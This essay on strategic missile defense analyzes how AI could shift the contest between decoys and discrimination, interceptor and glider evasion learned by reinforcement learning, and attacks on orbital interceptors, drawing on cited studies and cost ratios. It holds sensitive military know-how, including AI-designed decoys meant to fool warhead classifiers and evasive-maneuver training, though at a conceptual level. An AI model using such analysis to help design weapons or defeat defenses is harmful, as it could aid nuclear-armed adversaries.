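The rival can use the same simulations as the builder. *L1-Constrained Fractional-Order Gradient Descent*, for instance, uses a simulator that combines orbital motion, radar reflections and signal losses to test a method for measuring cone-shaped targets. A builder could use such a simulator to train a classifier, and a rival could use one to see which decoys the classifier confuses with a warhead. AI could search through thousands of decoy designs before the rival builds any.

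AI could also make it cheaper to vary decoys. Using a different decoy for every missile used to mean repeating much of the engineering, which is the part of the cost that AI can cut most. The factory would lose some of the savings from making many identical items, but decoys are small and the rival needs relatively few of them. Variety also limits what the builder of the defense can learn by watching one flight test.

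Learned classifiers make mistakes that a rival can look for. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* describes AI as faster and better than people at finding things hidden in clutter, but also possible to fool in various ways. A rival could find these mistakes most easily with a copy of the builder's software. Without one, it could train its own classifier on similar simulations and look for decoys that fool it, hoping that the builder's software has the same weaknesses, but it would have no way to check before a war.

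AI has done better against decoys that weren't designed to fool it. TechRadar's *China says new AI missile system can track US F-35s* describes Chinese software that recognizes fighter jets by their heat and reportedly ignores flares, with over 90 percent accuracy on simulated targets. A warhead is harder to identify because it can be hidden inside a balloon, whereas a pilot can't hide an aircraft inside a flare. Flares are also very hot and look little like aircraft to a detailed sensor.

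### Neither side knows what it will face

The builder's main difficulty is the lack of labeled examples of the decoys it will meet in a war. It can steal designs or build its own imitations, but the rival's flight tests may never show it the best decoys. Xu, Liu and colleagues, radar researchers at Xidian University in China, write that existing neural networks do poorly with few training samples and can't by themselves recognize that an object belongs to a class they have never seen. A program trained on "warhead," "balloon" and "rocket stage" will assign a new kind of object to one of those three.

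Xu, Liu and colleagues propose a method that can reject unfamiliar objects. That would help a surveillance radar, whose operators can take a second look, but a missile defense still has to decide whether to shoot. A rival can use up its interceptors with strange-looking decoys if it shoots at unfamiliar objects, or make the warhead look strange if it doesn't.

The builder can respond by generating thousands of varied simulated decoys, including many that no engineer would think of, and training its software on all of them. This should make the software less dependent on any one guess about the rival. But the training can't help the software tell decoys from warheads if the rival has removed the measurable differences between them, and it covers only the kinds of deception that the simulator can represent.

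The rival is uncertain too, because it doesn't know exactly which wavelengths the builder's sensors cover, where they will be or how small a temperature difference they can detect. A decoy that looks just like a warhead on the rival's own radar might stand out on an infrared camera in orbit. If the builder secretly deployed a new kind of sensor, decoys that had worked for decades might suddenly fail. The United States has tried to develop such sensors, including lasers on drones to examine the threat cloud, but the Pentagon requested no money for that program for 2022.

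The rival can tolerate more uncertainty than a missile-defense builder planning a first strike. But if the rival overestimates its decoys, it might build too few missiles or submarines to deter an attack without the decoys.

During an attack, the builder could begin collecting the labeled examples it lacked. If the first interceptors hit several objects, the flashes might show which were heavy and which were balloons, and AI could update its classifier before the next shots. The United States already has a sensor system of this kind, with 22 simple detectors on commercial satellites. The American Physical Society panel thinks the system might tell a destroyed warhead from a balloon but is less sure that it could tell a warhead from a piece of the booster. The method also works only if the missiles carry similar decoys and arrive far enough apart for the update to help.

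### Orbital interceptors in midcourse

In February 2026 the MIT physicists Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright criticized plans to use Golden Dome's orbital interceptors in midcourse as well as in the boost phase. They wrote in Defense One that the reason for putting interceptors in space was to hit missiles before they released their decoys. An orbital interceptor used in midcourse faces the same threat cloud as a ground-based one and costs far more to keep in place. Gronlund and Wright expect the satellites to need replacing about every ten years.

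Midcourse defense needs far fewer satellites than boost-phase defense because each interceptor has more time to reach its target. Gronlund and Wright accept this and put the available time at perhaps 15 minutes, compared with less than three in boost. At 4 kilometers per second, an interceptor could cover 3,600 kilometers in 15 minutes, instead of 580 kilometers in the Hami example. By the same constellation formula, the builder would need only about 8 interceptors in orbit for each target, instead of 300. This figure is rough because gravity bends an interceptor's path over such distances.

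Decoys can cancel that saving. One boost-phase interceptor can stop a missile with everything on board, but midcourse defense needs one interceptor for each object it can't rule out as a warhead. The two approaches need equally large fleets when each missile presents about 36 such objects, for example one warhead and 35 convincing decoys. If the builder's software could dismiss nine out of ten decoys, the rival would need about 350 decoys per missile to cancel the saving. If the rival switched to missiles that burn for 100 seconds, boost-phase defense would need many more satellites, and midcourse defense would need the smaller fleet up to about 220 such objects per missile. Good discrimination is therefore worth more to the builder when its rival has fast-burning missiles.

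Whether midcourse defense is more expensive in space depends on the price of a satellite. At the $4.3 million that Stein and colleagues assumed, 8 satellites cost about $36 million, and replacing them once brings the 20-year total to about $72 million, close to the price of one existing ground-based interceptor. At the CBO's average of $22 million per satellite, the same fleet would cost nearly $370 million. The $4.3 million figure is for a boost-phase satellite, which lacks the wide infrared optics that midcourse interception requires.

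Wright also objects in his longer paper that if the interceptors attack early in midcourse, the sensors have less time to watch the objects than they would for a ground-based interception, and so collect less information for telling warheads from decoys. The builder could launch an interceptor early and choose its target during flight, as long as its communications survived. Waiting longer to launch would improve the information but reduce the distance each interceptor could cover, so the builder would again need more satellites.

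### Quantity, hiding and better sensors

RAND Corporation researchers Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) examine how AI could affect similar contests outside missile defense, including those between quantity and quality and between hiding and finding. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, they advise the US military to look for ways to use AI that take advantage of large numbers and deception.

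ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes an example in which 950 cheap drones defeat a force of better ones. It uses Lanchester's square law, a model from the First World War in which a force's strength is the quality of each unit times the square of the number of units. Under this law, having twice as many units offsets an opponent's fourfold advantage in quality.

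Decoys don't follow the square law, because they don't shoot back. Each additional decoy uses up about as many interceptors as the one before. The side that can add units more cheaply still has the advantage in numbers.

RAND's advice on deception supports the view that AI can help the side that hides as well as the side that searches. The advice applies only partly to orbital defense, because the report is about warfare in general. On the ground, a military can hide among forests, buildings and civilian traffic, which an AI has to sort through to find it. Hiding is harder in space, where nothing blocks the view and the rival has to bring its own clutter, such as decoys, but a warhead only has to stay hidden for half an hour.

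Obering thinks that cheaper launches, better sensors and communications, faster computers and AI have shifted the odds toward the defense since the 1980s. He concedes that today's ground-based system can handle only simple decoys and would struggle against Russia's or China's. He proposes a constellation of sensors that would follow every object from launch to destruction. If the sensors detected each object as it left the missile, they might identify the warhead, and the defense could then track it. In the AFPC's *Defense Dossier* (2025), the editors are more confident still. They write that the United States can build a comprehensive defense and that the question now is whether it will choose to.

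Obering's best evidence concerns tracking. Two demonstration satellites launched in 2009 tracked missiles accurately enough that, in several tests in 2013, ship-launched interceptors hit their targets using the satellites' data. Those tests showed that sensors in space can guide an interceptor to an object, which is a different task from telling which object is the warhead. A rival can also make it harder to watch warheads and decoys being released. Wright lists methods that the United States and the Soviet Union studied or developed, such as releasing warheads while the last stage is still burning or propelling decoys with their own small rockets.

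## Maneuvering warheads and the speed of adaptation in war

Even after a defense has found a warhead, the warhead can make each interceptor more likely to miss by changing course. Decoys and large salvos instead use up interceptors. Steering depends heavily on software, the part of a weapon whose development AI speeds up most, and better software can help both the warhead and the interceptor.

### Reentry vehicles and gliders

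A maneuvering reentry vehicle is a warhead that can steer in the atmosphere. It coasts through space on the same kind of path as an ordinary warhead and starts to turn only when it reaches the air, about a minute before impact. A midcourse defense can therefore predict where it will be, but a terminal defense can't.

A hypersonic glide vehicle also launches on a rocket, but it drops back into the upper atmosphere early and uses lift to glide most of the distance at more than five times the speed of sound. *PRC Research on AI-Enabled “Intercept Avoid” Technologies For Hypersonic Missiles* (Osborn, 2026) gives Pentagon estimates that China's DF-17 glider has a range of up to 2,000 kilometers and its DF-27 up to 8,000. The defense can't work out a glider's destination from its launch, and kill vehicles built for the vacuum of space can't follow it into the air. The glider can't use light decoys,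 though, because air drag would quickly make a balloon fall behind.

Gliders are also hard to track. Osborn explains that they pass from one radar's field of view to the next too fast for radars on the ground, at sea or in the air to follow them continuously. The United States is trying to solve this with satellites in lower orbits, and launched the first of a new type, the Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor, in 2024. Obering cites a later test in which the Missile Defense Agency used data from these satellites to guide an upgraded SM-6, a ship-launched interceptor, in a simulated intercept. He adds that a glider is already under great heat and stress, so a laser or a burst of fragments might destroy it without a direct hit.

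A glider needs a booster, and Obering points out that it is vulnerable while the booster burns. A boost-phase interceptor that reaches the booster in time stops a glider, a maneuvering reentry vehicle or an ordinary warhead equally well. Maneuvering warheads therefore counter only midcourse and terminal defenses, and a rival that fears a boost-phase defense must also pay for faster-burning missiles.

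Golden Dome's planned orbital interceptors are also supposed to hit hypersonic missiles as they fly through the atmosphere. This is harder because an interceptor diving from orbit into the air needs a heat shield and a sensor that can see through the hot gas around it.

### What a turn costs each side

An interceptor has to react to the target's turns. By the time it has noticed a turn and swung around to follow, the target has already moved. Suppose the target starts to turn with acceleration a_T when t seconds remain before impact, and the interceptor responds after a delay of d seconds. To make up the lost ground, the interceptor needs an acceleration of at least

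a_I = a_T × (t / (t − d))²

*Kill-Probability-Maximization Guidance* (2026) simulates a three-second encounter between an interceptor that can turn at 45 g (45 times the acceleration of gravity at the Earth's surface) and a target that can turn at 20 g. Both fly at 2.5 kilometers per second. If the interceptor responds with a delay of 0.2 seconds, it can cancel any turn that begins at least 0.6 seconds before impact. With the same delay, an interceptor limited to 25 g could cancel only turns that begin at least 1.9 seconds before impact. Better software can shorten the delay, but the interceptor's body and engines or fins limit how hard it can turn.

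Superior speed matters most in a chase. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz, 2026) gave two simulated drones equal abilities because a single pursuer can't catch a faster evader. A missile interceptor avoids this problem by meeting its target head-on. In a simulation in *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (Gaudet, 2026), the interceptor flies at 2.3 to 2.6 kilometers per second and the target at 3 to 4, yet the interceptor usually hits, although it gets only one pass.

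The target's speed also makes it more agile in air, because the available turning force grows with the square of speed. A target that can turn at 4 g at 2.5 kilometers per second can turn at almost 8 g at 3.5 kilometers per second and the same altitude. Gaudet's interceptor could turn five times as hard as the target at equal speed and altitude, but in the last moments of a typical run, the two were turning about equally hard.

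Turning slows the warhead, because the lift it needs to turn brings drag with it. If a glider's lift is K times its drag and all the lift goes into the turn, turning through an angle θ (in radians) reduces its speed from v₀ to

v = v₀ e^(−θ/K)

With K at 2.5, the glider loses 19 percent of its speed in a 30-degree turn and 19 percent of the remaining speed when it turns back. Ten swings of 10 degrees each would halve its speed and greatly shorten its range.

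Researchers who design evasive flight have to allow for this. *Imitation-Reinforcement Learning Penetration Strategy for Hypersonic Vehicle in Gliding Phase* (2025), a study from China's Harbin Institute of Technology, limits how steeply its simulated glider can bank so that it still reaches its target. *Intelligent Penetration Guidance for Hypersonic Missiles via Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control* (2025) warns that a missile that maneuvers too much may escape the interceptor but miss its target. Control surfaces and extra heat shielding also take up weight that could have gone to more warheads or decoys.

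In space, a warhead has to burn fuel to change course. At the exhaust speed Wright uses, 2.75 kilometers per second, a 300-kilogram warhead needs about 11 kilograms of propellant to change its velocity by 100 meters per second, which takes it more than 50 kilometers from its old path within ten minutes. This first burn takes little propellant, but the warhead then needs a second burn to get back on course. Any balloons traveling with it would continue along the old path, so the defense could tell which object was the warhead. And if the first burn comes early, the interceptor has time to correct its own course.

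### Pursuit and evasion as a game

Osborn reports that engineers program much of a glider's maneuvering before launch. A fixed pattern of turns is enough to disrupt a defense that expects a smooth path, but defenders who learn the pattern can prepare for it. The warhead would be harder to intercept if it could react to the interceptor.

Mathematicians call this a pursuit–evasion game. Each side continually adjusts its course in response to the other. The pursuer tries to minimize the distance of closest approach, and the evader tries to maximize it. The classical treatment is a differential game, in which equations describe how both craft can move. The solution is a pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own.

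Each side needs a good model of the other to solve the equations, and it may not have one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) treats differential games as a reference point and reinforcement learning as a way to find strategies by practice. In reinforcement learning, a program tries moves in a simulation, receives a score, and gradually shifts toward the moves that scored well.

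The Harbin study trained its evader this way, using a glider that starts 50 kilometers from an interceptor modeled on the SM-6. The interceptor can't learn. It follows proportional navigation, a standard rule that makes it turn faster when the direction to its target changes faster. In 500 runs with varied starting conditions and sensor errors, the trained glider escaped 93 percent of the time, compared with 79.6 percent when it followed an expert rule from control theory. The interceptor's chance of success fell from 20.4 to 7 percent, so the defense would need about three interceptors for every one it needed before. The study counts any pass within 10 meters as an interception, so an interceptor that has to hit its target directly would do worse.

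Gaudet instead trained a program to steer the interceptor's fins. A run counted as a hit only if the interceptor came within 25 centimeters of the target. In 5,000 runs against a target that turned, weaved or swerved abruptly, the interceptor with the trained program hit 95 percent of the time, and one with a standard autopilot hit 70 percent. Gaudet calculated that it would take 2.5 interceptors with the standard autopilot to match one with the trained program. When the target could turn twice as hard, the hit rates fell to 83 and 52 percent. The target followed a script in all the runs and could not learn.

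Those rates also assume exact knowledge of the target's velocity. In *Reinforcement Learning for Target Jerk Estimation in Interceptor Homing Phase*, Gaudet, Durant and Furfaro (2026) drop that assumption in a similar simulation and train a program to estimate how the target's acceleration is changing. With realistic sensors, the interceptor hits 62 percent of the time using the program, compared with 40 percent using a standard tracking method and 47 percent using a more advanced one. With exact knowledge of the velocity, it would hit 91 percent of the time, so AI recovered less than half of the hits lost to imperfect tracking.

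The difference between 40 and 62 percent still greatly affects how many interceptors the builder needs. If misses are independent, a 99 percent chance of stopping one warhead requires nine shots at 40 percent but only five at 62 percent. Each study therefore found that AI gave its user a large advantage over an opponent that couldn't adapt. The results can't be compared to see which side would win, because the studies used different vehicles, distances and definitions of a hit.

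### When both sides learn

Drones are the best place to look for evidence on this question because researchers have trained both sides against each other. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) simulated three drones with nets chasing a fourth that could fly just as well. They trained some pursuers against an evader that followed a fixed rule, and others by self-play, in which each side practices against saved versions of an opponent that is also learning. The table shows how often the pursuers caught the evader within ten seconds.

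| Pursuers | Evader with a fixed rule | Evader trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against the fixed rule | 65.2% | 3.5% |
| Trained by self-play | 88.1% | 88.4% |

The pursuers almost never caught the evader when only the evader learned by self-play. When both sides learned this way, the pursuers caught it as often as they had caught an evader that followed a fixed rule. An equal opportunity to learn therefore favored the pursuers in this game, where they outnumbered the evader three to one and had it confined to a small part of the arena. An interceptor facing a warhead has neither advantage, unless the builder can afford several shots at each warhead.

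The 3.5 percent figure also exaggerates the evader's skill. In 84 percent of those runs a pursuer crashed, often because it was flying near other drones or near walls, which don't exist in the upper atmosphere. But the crashes show how badly a program can fail against an opponent unlike the one it trained on. Gaudet and colleagues found a milder failure in a tracking program that had trained on weaving and swerving targets. Against a simple steady turn, it hit 72 percent of the time, while the standard method hit 83 percent.

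In the earlier one-on-one study, Gavin and colleagues saw the advantage alternate between the pursuer and the evader during training. The pursuer found a quick way to catch the evader, the evader learned to avoid it, and the pursuer found another. After several such cycles the results stabilized, which suggests that the two were approaching a point where neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. The researchers then flew the trained drones in an indoor arena.

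This training didn't need much computing power. Training both sides in the three-on-one study took about five and a half hours on one high-end gaming graphics card. The Harbin glider's program needs less than 0.2 milliseconds for each decision on an ordinary computer processor. A missile program would need far more detailed simulations, but a rival several years behind in AI would probably have enough computing power to train an evasive warhead. A large lead in AI would help more with building accurate simulations and better sensors than with training.

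### What the simulations leave out

In self-play, each side practices against its real opponent millions of times. The builder of the interceptors and the rival with the warheads can't do that, so each has to train against its own guess about the other. The Harbin researchers based their guess on a well-known American interceptor with a textbook guidance rule, so a secret change to that rule might undo some of the glider's training. The builder has the same problem if the rival keeps its best maneuvers out of flight tests.

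The simulations also make sensing easier than it would be in war. Gavin and Bronz give every drone the exact position and velocity of its opponent. The Harbin glider receives the interceptor's position at a distance of 50 kilometers, with a typical error of about 100 meters. A real glider would need a sensor that could find a small interceptor through the hot gas around the glider's nose, and the sensor would add weight. Without one, the glider would have to maneuver blindly or rely on data from elsewhere.

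Air at these speeds is also hard to simulate. Gaudet notes that heating can bend the body and fins during flight, so a vehicle may handle differently from its computer model. When the simulated air forces differed from the model by up to 40 percent, the trained interceptor's hit rate fell from 95 to 84 percent. The loss was modest, but its training had included errors of about that size. Only flight tests can show whether the real errors are larger, and those tests take far longer than the training.

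Most of these engagements are also slower than an intercontinental attack. Gaudet's targets fly at about half the speed of an intercontinental warhead. *Intelligent Penetration Guidance for Hypersonic Missiles via Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control* runs its baseline test at 800 meters per second, about half the usual threshold for hypersonic flight.

No public evidence shows that any country has deployed weapons that use AI to evade interceptors. Osborn discusses a 2022 paper from the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics that proposed training gliders to do this. He also cites a 2025 article in the state-owned *Global Times* that credited the DF-17 missile with a "stronger defense penetrating capability." He thinks the two might be connected but finds no proof, and he warns that the newspaper may exaggerate. He also doubts that neural networks will be reliable enough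 to guide evasion in the near term.

### Adaptation in Ukraine and Iran

Pimpale expects the state with better AI to develop answers to countermeasures much faster than its rival can develop new countermeasures. Recent wars give some idea of how quickly such exchanges can move when neither side has a large lead in AI. In the autumn of 2025, Ukraine intercepted a smaller share of Russian ballistic missiles after Russia changed their flight paths. An attacker may be able to make such a change by updating the software in missiles it already has. The defender then has to record the new paths, work out how to respond and update equipment that is in use every night.

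Obering argues that without regional defenses, hundreds or even thousands more people would have died in Israel, in the Gulf countries and aboard US ships during the 2026 war with Iran. He also writes that the United States has successfully used its THAAD and SM-3 interceptors in combat in the Middle East. But the number of lives saved doesn't show whether more missiles got through as the war went on, or how fast the defenders used up their interceptors. Stocks matter because factories can't replace interceptors as quickly as engineers can update software. If a software update raised each interceptor's chance of a hit from 40 to 62 percent, as in the simulation by Gaudet and colleagues, the same stock could stop about 55 percent more missiles.

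These cases concern the pace of adaptation in general, and neither isolates an effect of AI. Russia could have changed its missiles' flight paths without AI. Regional missiles are also easier to hit than intercontinental ones because they arrive more slowly, and easier to study because both sides in a long war see the results of many attacks. Either side can therefore change a failed tactic by the following week.

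A nuclear exchange would give neither side that chance. By the time the builder learned how the rival's warheads maneuvered, most of them would already have landed. The builder would therefore have to prepare in peacetime for maneuvers it had never seen, and the rival would have to choose those maneuvers without knowing how well the interceptors could follow them.

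## Attacks on the satellites themselves

A rival can also destroy or disable the interceptors before they fire. Because a satellite stays in view for years, compared with about half an hour for a warhead, the rival can study it, practice against similar objects and choose when to attack.

### Why interceptors in low orbit are exposed

A satellite with its engine off follows a path that radar operators can predict hours ahead. Interceptors would typically orbit at around 500 kilometers and pass over the rival's territory every day.

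The rival needs to destroy only the interceptors within reach of its missiles. In the Hami example, with a 15-second release time, the builder needs 22,985 interceptors in orbit to keep 110 within reach of the field's 110 silos. If China destroyed those 110, less than 0.5% of the fleet, every missile in the field could get through. Destroying fewer would still help, because each interceptor destroyed lets roughly one more missile through.

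But the gap moves, because satellites at that altitude travel about 450 kilometers a minute. None stays within reach of the silos for more than about three minutes, so the rival has to hit its targets at almost the same time and launch its missiles at once.

The Heritage Foundation's *Brilliant Pebbles* argued that the system would survive a Soviet attack because it had vast numbers of small, separate interceptors, whereas an earlier design had clustered them on 200 or fewer platforms. The separate interceptors probably would survive, but those on the far side of the world can't fill a gap over the silos. In *Notes on Space, Satellites, and Survivability*, even Canavan (1991), a leading advocate of the system, listed Brilliant Pebbles among the satellites most at risk in the near term.

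### What Russia and China have tested

The Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks weapons against satellites, follows 13 countries. It considers the arsenals of the United States, Russia and China the most significant, according to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026). The foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) finds that countries at war have so far used only non-destructive means, such as jamming, against satellites.

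The best-tested destructive weapons are missiles launched from the ground that ram a satellite without entering orbit. China destroyed one of its old weather satellites this way in 2007. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, current as of July 2026, describes that weapon's successor as operational against satellites in low orbits. The Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) says only that, after more than a dozen tests, the capability is likely mature and possibly deployed on mobile launchers.

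Russia's equivalent is Nudol, which destroyed a dead Soviet satellite in November 2021. *The Dangerous Fallout of Russia’s Anti-Satellite Missile Test* (Panda, 2021) puts the collision at an altitude of about 480 kilometers, close to where an orbital interceptor would fly. *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (Secure World Foundation, 2024) counts eleven known or suspected flight tests of Nudol, at least eight of them probably successful. But *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-satellite Testing Fact Sheet* (Samson, 2026) still lists its operational status as uncertain.

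Neither country has publicly shown that it can hit dozens of satellites at once. Such an attack would require assigning a hundred or more weapons to moving targets within minutes, and AI could help with that. AI would probably also cut the price of each weapon about as much as it cuts the price of an orbital interceptor, because both consist of a small rocket and a homing vehicle.

Lasers on the ground can dazzle a satellite's sensors or, at higher power, damage them. The U.S. Space Force reports that China has several lasers that can do this and may have lasers that can damage a satellite's structure by the late 2020s. Russia has deployed its Peresvet laser with five missile divisions to hide mobile missiles from reconnaissance satellites. Stein and colleagues think Russia could easily use it against orbital interceptors or their sensor satellites. However, a laser can hold its beam on only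 one satellite at a time, and clouds block the beam. AI might improve the aim, but a laser's power depends on its hardware.

A third kind of weapon is a satellite that approaches its target in orbit. *Russian Co-orbital Anti-satellite Testing Fact Sheet* (Samson, 2026) explains that the same close approaches can serve inspection or attack, so it is hard to tell which one is intended. In the CSIS panel discussion *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), Clayton Swope suggested watching for satellites that share another satellite's orbital plane. Most satellites in low orbit have no reason to do this, and a satellite already in the right plane needs little fuel to close in.

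The U.S. Space Force counts launches of probable Russian anti-satellite weapon prototypes in five separate years since 2017. One of these satellites ejected an object in a weapon test. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said in April 2026 that Russia was now fielding operational weapons of this type, according to Ars Technica's *US Space Command* (2026). In May, Russia moved four military satellites close to a Western commercial radar satellite that Ukraine uses.

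China tested an orbital weapon in late October 2026. *How China's space weapons could threaten America* (Cook, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the device had entered low orbit several months earlier and is part of a larger weapon that could attack another satellite, possibly with a missile. The Pentagon confirmed that it knew of the test. *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (Novelly, 2026) includes a photograph of the Chinese satellite Shiyan-33 after a test.

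Satellites that approach and attack other satellites are poorly suited to countering thousands of interceptors. Each has to reach orbit, so it costs as much per kilogram to launch as its target, and can threaten only satellites in nearby orbits. These weapons are better suited to attacking the much smaller number of sensor satellites that guide the interceptors. Russian military writers argue that AI could make them more reliable, because close maneuvers demand more precision than a human pilot can provide (articles reviewed in Stein, 2026, *Taking LEO Off the Board*).

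A single nuclear explosion in orbit could disable a large constellation. *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026) covers a Defense Intelligence Agency report that such a Russian weapon could quickly disable or degrade thousands of satellites. The explosion would immediately damage satellites in its line of sight and strengthen the Earth's radiation belts, which would harm others more slowly. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Revives Nuclear Anti-Satellite Weapons Concerns* cites Telstar 1, a communications satellite damaged by radiation after high-altitude nuclear tests in 1962.

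Stein thinks Golden Dome gives Russia a stronger reason to build this weapon. Russia has already put a satellite into an unusual orbit near the radiation belts, perhaps to test electronics for it, though the satellite appears to have failed. Using the weapon would harm Russia's own satellites, and stationing it in orbit would violate the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, but neither would do much to deter a government that was already retaliating against a nuclear strike. The weapon relies on old technology, so a rival doesn't need advanced AI to build it. North Korea announced in February 2026 that it wanted "special assets" for attacking satellites, and Stein and colleagues would not be surprised if these included a nuclear-armed missile.

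### The 40-to-1 estimate

*ASATs vs. Brilliant Pebbles* (Speed, 1990), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gives the best-known estimate of the cost of attacking orbital interceptors. It compares the price of a Brilliant Pebbles satellite with that of a small, non-nuclear missile launched from the ground to destroy it. A missile that only has to reach an altitude of 500 kilometers needs a speed of about 3.5 kilometers per second, while putting a satellite into orbit at that altitude takes about 9.7. Speed estimates that, because of this difference, launching the satellite takes a rocket about seven times as heavy as the missile needs for the same payload.

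For an attack that opens a gap just before the rival launches its missiles, Speed's ratio is

E = S / (β × A)

Here S is the cost of a satellite in orbit, A the cost of the weapon that destroys it, and β the share of the fleet within reach of the rival's missiles. With S at $2 million, A at $0.5 million and β at 0.1, the ratio is 40, so the builder would have to spend $40 to replace the protection that the rival destroys for $1.

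Speed's β of 0.1 also counts interceptors that arrive after burnout, while the missile is still releasing its warheads. Counting only those that arrive during boost lowers β to 0.01 or 0.02 and raises the ratio to between 200 and 400.

The 40-to-1 figure assumes that the satellites don't dodge, release decoys or fire rockets at the incoming weapon, and that every shot hits. Speed's price for the weapon is somewhat cautious, since he doubled the $250,000 total for its parts. But Stein and colleagues point out that the weapons Russia and China have tested probably cost much more than those in his study.

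A higher price for the ground-launched weapon matters less than it might seem, because in the Hami example the builder needs 209 satellites in orbit for each one within reach. The table gives the ratio for three weapon prices: Speed's figure in today's money, the $20 million price of a long-range missile, and the roughly $70 million price of an American ground-based interceptor. For the satellites, it uses the current low estimate and two cases in which AI cuts the orbital interceptor's price tenfold and launch also becomes much cheaper.

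| Price of a satellite in orbit | Cost of keeping one more within reach | Ratio if the weapon costs $1.25 million | Ratio if it costs $20 million | Ratio if it costs $70 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.3 million | $900 million | 720 | 45 | 13 |
| $490,000 | $100 million | 80 | 5 | 1.5 |
| $144,000 | $30 million | 24 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The ratio in the table favors the rival in every case but one, even though the rival gets no AI speedup. But a rival would hardly pay $70 million to destroy one interceptor when launching an extra $20 million missile would use one up. Attacking the satellites is the better choice only if the weapon costs less than a missile. No public evidence shows that Russia or China has built a weapon as cheap as the one in Speed's study.

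### A war of attrition

Speed thought the Soviet Union was more likely to shoot down satellites in peacetime than as the first move in a nuclear war. It could claim to be defending itself against orbiting weapons meant to disarm it. He suggested that its most logical strategy might be to destroy each interceptor as soon as it reached orbit. The United States could retaliate against Soviet satellites, but it probably depended more on its satellites than the Soviet Union did on its own.

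In such a war the rival has no deadline, so the number of interceptors within reach of the silos at a given moment doesn't matter. The ratio is the price of a satellite divided by the price of the weapon. Speed put this ratio at 4. With today's low satellite price and the price of his weapon adjusted for inflation, it is still 3.4.

A lead in AI could change this result more easily than it could change the result of a sudden attack. If satellites cost $144,000 and the rival's weapon still costs $1.25 million, the ratio falls to 0.12, so the rival spends more than eight times as much as the builder. If AI also makes the rival's weapon ten times cheaper, the ratio returns to about 1.2. AI could also help the builder deploy the fleet faster, leaving the rival less time to stop it.

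Debris is another reason for restraint in peacetime. The Secure World Foundation reports that anti-satellite tests by four countries have produced 6,904 cataloged pieces of debris, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. Nudol's one hit in 2021 created more than 1,800 pieces. If China destroyed hundreds of interceptors, the debris would endanger its own satellites. China has more to lose than it once did, with about 1,500 payloads in orbit by June 2026.

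### How the builder can protect its satellites

A satellite can dodge if it detects the attack in time. But dodging takes fuel in proportion to the satellite's mass, and an interceptor satellite weighs far more than the homing vehicle chasing it. Speed calculates that a homing vehicle carrying half its own mass in fuel can shift its path by 120 kilometers in about 100 seconds. For a 15-kilogram vehicle, that is 7.5 kilograms of fuel. A 715-kilogram satellite would need about 360 kilograms to change its speed by as much, which would add $1.5 million to its launch cost at today's prices.

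AI could help the satellite spot a small launch and choose the best moment to dodge. A late dodge gives the homing vehicle less time to respond, but it requires powerful thrusters, which add still more mass. Each dodge also leaves the satellite less fuel for the next attack.

Decoys add less mass. If a satellite releases a cloud of them when it detects a launch, the rival has to attack every object or work out which one is real. This reverses the roles in the midcourse contest, because the builder hides its satellite and the rival has to find it. AI can help the builder design decoys and help the rival tell them apart from the satellite.

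Speed calculated that if the two sides spent equal amounts, saving half the satellites under attack would take 110 one-pound decoys (about 50 kilograms in all) or 185 one-kilogram decoys per satellite. Saving 70 percent would take 2,800 of the heavier ones. At 1990 launch prices, the 185 decoys would have cost more than the satellite they protected. At today's $4,200 per kilogram, launching them would cost about $780,000, or 18 percent of the cost of a $4.3 million satellite.

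The decoys work only briefly, because drag from even the thin air at orbital altitude would let radar operators identify them within days. A satellite that released decoys at every suspicious launch would soon run out, and the rival could cause false alarms on purpose. AI that could tell a feint from an attack would help the builder save the decoys for real attacks.

The builder could also arm its satellites with small defensive rockets or give them armed escorts. The United States acknowledged on September 14, 2026, that it already has weapons in orbit. *U.S. Weapons in Orbit* (West, 2026) quotes Air Force Secretary Troy Meink as saying they could defend US forces "against hostile adversary action." China responded by warning against turning space into a "battlefield," according to CBS News' *U.S. confirms for the first time that it has deployed weapons*. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson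 and Brett, 2026) reports that France, Germany, India and Japan have shown interest in "bodyguard" satellites.

A few defensive rockets could protect a valuable sensor satellite, but protecting thousands of interceptors this way would be expensive. Speed estimated that a defensive rocket might weigh about 23 kilograms, so ten would add 230 kilograms to each satellite. Each rocket would need nearly the same electronics as an interceptor, so it would cost nearly as much. If the defensive rocket and the attacking weapon each worked nine times out of ten, a satellite would have a 39 percent chance of surviving ten attacks and a 6 percent chance of surviving thirty. AI could help the rockets find the attacking weapons, which are small and cold, and divide the targets among themselves.

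Spares require the most mass. Keeping one more interceptor over the Hami field takes 209 satellites, which together weigh about 150 metric tons, while the rocket that Speed proposed for destroying a satellite weighs about 360 kilograms. AI can make the spares cheaper, but it can't stop their orbits from carrying them away from the silos.

Rapid replacement adds no mass in orbit until the builder needs it. A Falcon 9 could carry 24 of these satellites, so replacing 110 would take at least five launches, and more if the satellites had to go into many different orbits. Rapid replacement would be useful in a war of attrition, where cheaper production through AI would help a great deal, but not against a rival that opens a gap and launches its missiles within minutes.

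Finally, the builder can attack the anti-satellite weapons on the ground. This requires no additions to the satellites, and AI could help find mobile launchers in satellite images. But in peacetime, bombing Russian or Chinese territory could start the war the builder hoped to avoid.

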